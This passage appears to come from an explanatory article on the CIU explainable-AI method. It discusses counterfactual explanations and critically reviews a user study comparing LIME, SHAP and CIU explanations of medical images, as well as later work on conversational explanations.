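A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of the case that would get a different result. For the refused applicant, it might be, "You would have been approved if x₁ had been 0.75." In the AND example, a search that can change several features at once would find that both inputs need to be 1. The explanation can't be null if some allowed change alters the decision and the search finds it.

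It tells the explainee less about the other features. Raising x₂ or x₃ would also work for the refused applicant, but someone who sees just the first suggestion might think only x₁ matters. Someone also has to choose a target result and a way to measure the size of a change. The smallest change may not be the easiest for the applicant to make.

In 2023, Främling described the bars of the potential influence plot as having a "counterfactual" aspect. The 2024 paper makes the more careful claim that the plot partly answers "what if?" It adds that users need more information to know exactly what to change, whether the change is possible and what it would cost. The plot can help someone decide which changes to try first, but even that requires checking the effect of changing several features together.

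### Tests with people

The main user test of CIU is in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* (Knapič, Malhi and colleagues, 2021). Sixty people without medical training looked at 16 images of the gut taken by a capsule camera and decided whether each showed bleeding, first without explanations and then with them. One group of 20 got explanations from LIME, another from SHAP and the third from CIU. Afterwards, they saw 12 more explanations, five of them deliberately wrong, and judged which were correct.

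| Average result | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions without explanations, out of 16 | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| Correct decisions with explanations, out of 16 | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
| Explanations judged correctly, out of 12 | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
| Satisfaction, from 0 to 5 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |

The CIU group did best on every measure, but the evidence that CIU improved people's decisions is weak. The group's improvement from 14.30 to 14.90 was not statistically significant (p = 0.158) and may partly be due to practice, because participants saw the same images both times. The CIU group was also slightly better than the others before anyone saw an explanation. Its lead in correct decisions with explanations was not significant in two-sided tests against LIME (p = 0.120) or SHAP (p = 0.073).

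CIU's clearest advantage was in satisfaction, where it scored higher than LIME (p < 0.001) but not clearly higher than SHAP (p = 0.144). The CIU group was also better than the LIME group at judging explanations (p = 0.018), but not clearly better than the SHAP group (p = 0.073). Knapič and colleagues tested seven hypotheses about decisions and judging explanations without correcting for multiple tests. With a standard correction, none of those seven results would be significant, but CIU's advantage over LIME in satisfaction still would be.

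The study also didn't test the potential influence plot or null explanations. CIU's explanations were yellow outlines around parts of an image, much like LIME's, with no bars and no separate display of utility. SHAP's used green and red areas to show evidence for and against, so the style of the pictures could account for some of the differences. The results can't show whether people understand a half-filled bar or mistake the filled part for the feature's contribution to the prediction.

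Främling's 2024 paper left user studies to future work. It says that capabilities specific to CIU can't be compared with other methods, because the others don't have them. That may be true of the calculations, but researchers can still compare what people learn from each method. The experiment proposed earlier for the refused applicant's chart could include a fourth group that sees the potential influence plot and answers the same questions.

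More recent work has extended the method's uses without filling this gap. *Generation of Explanatory Content and Requirements for Social XAI* (Främling, Thommes and Wrede, 2026) lists questions that an explainee might ask in a conversation and uses CIU to show how software could answer most of them. *Exploration of Explaining Content* (Främling, Wrede and Thommes, 2026) outlines how to build such a conversational system on CIU. Neither abstract reports a test with users. Both chapters are in *Social explainable AI*, edited by Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues (2026). The book has a separate part on evaluation, which includes a chapter on measuring the outcomes of explanations.

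A conversation could help when one chart isn't enough. An applicant who sees no bars could ask whether changing two features together would help, and the software could calculate their joint CI. But the applicant would have to think of the question, or the software would have to suggest it.
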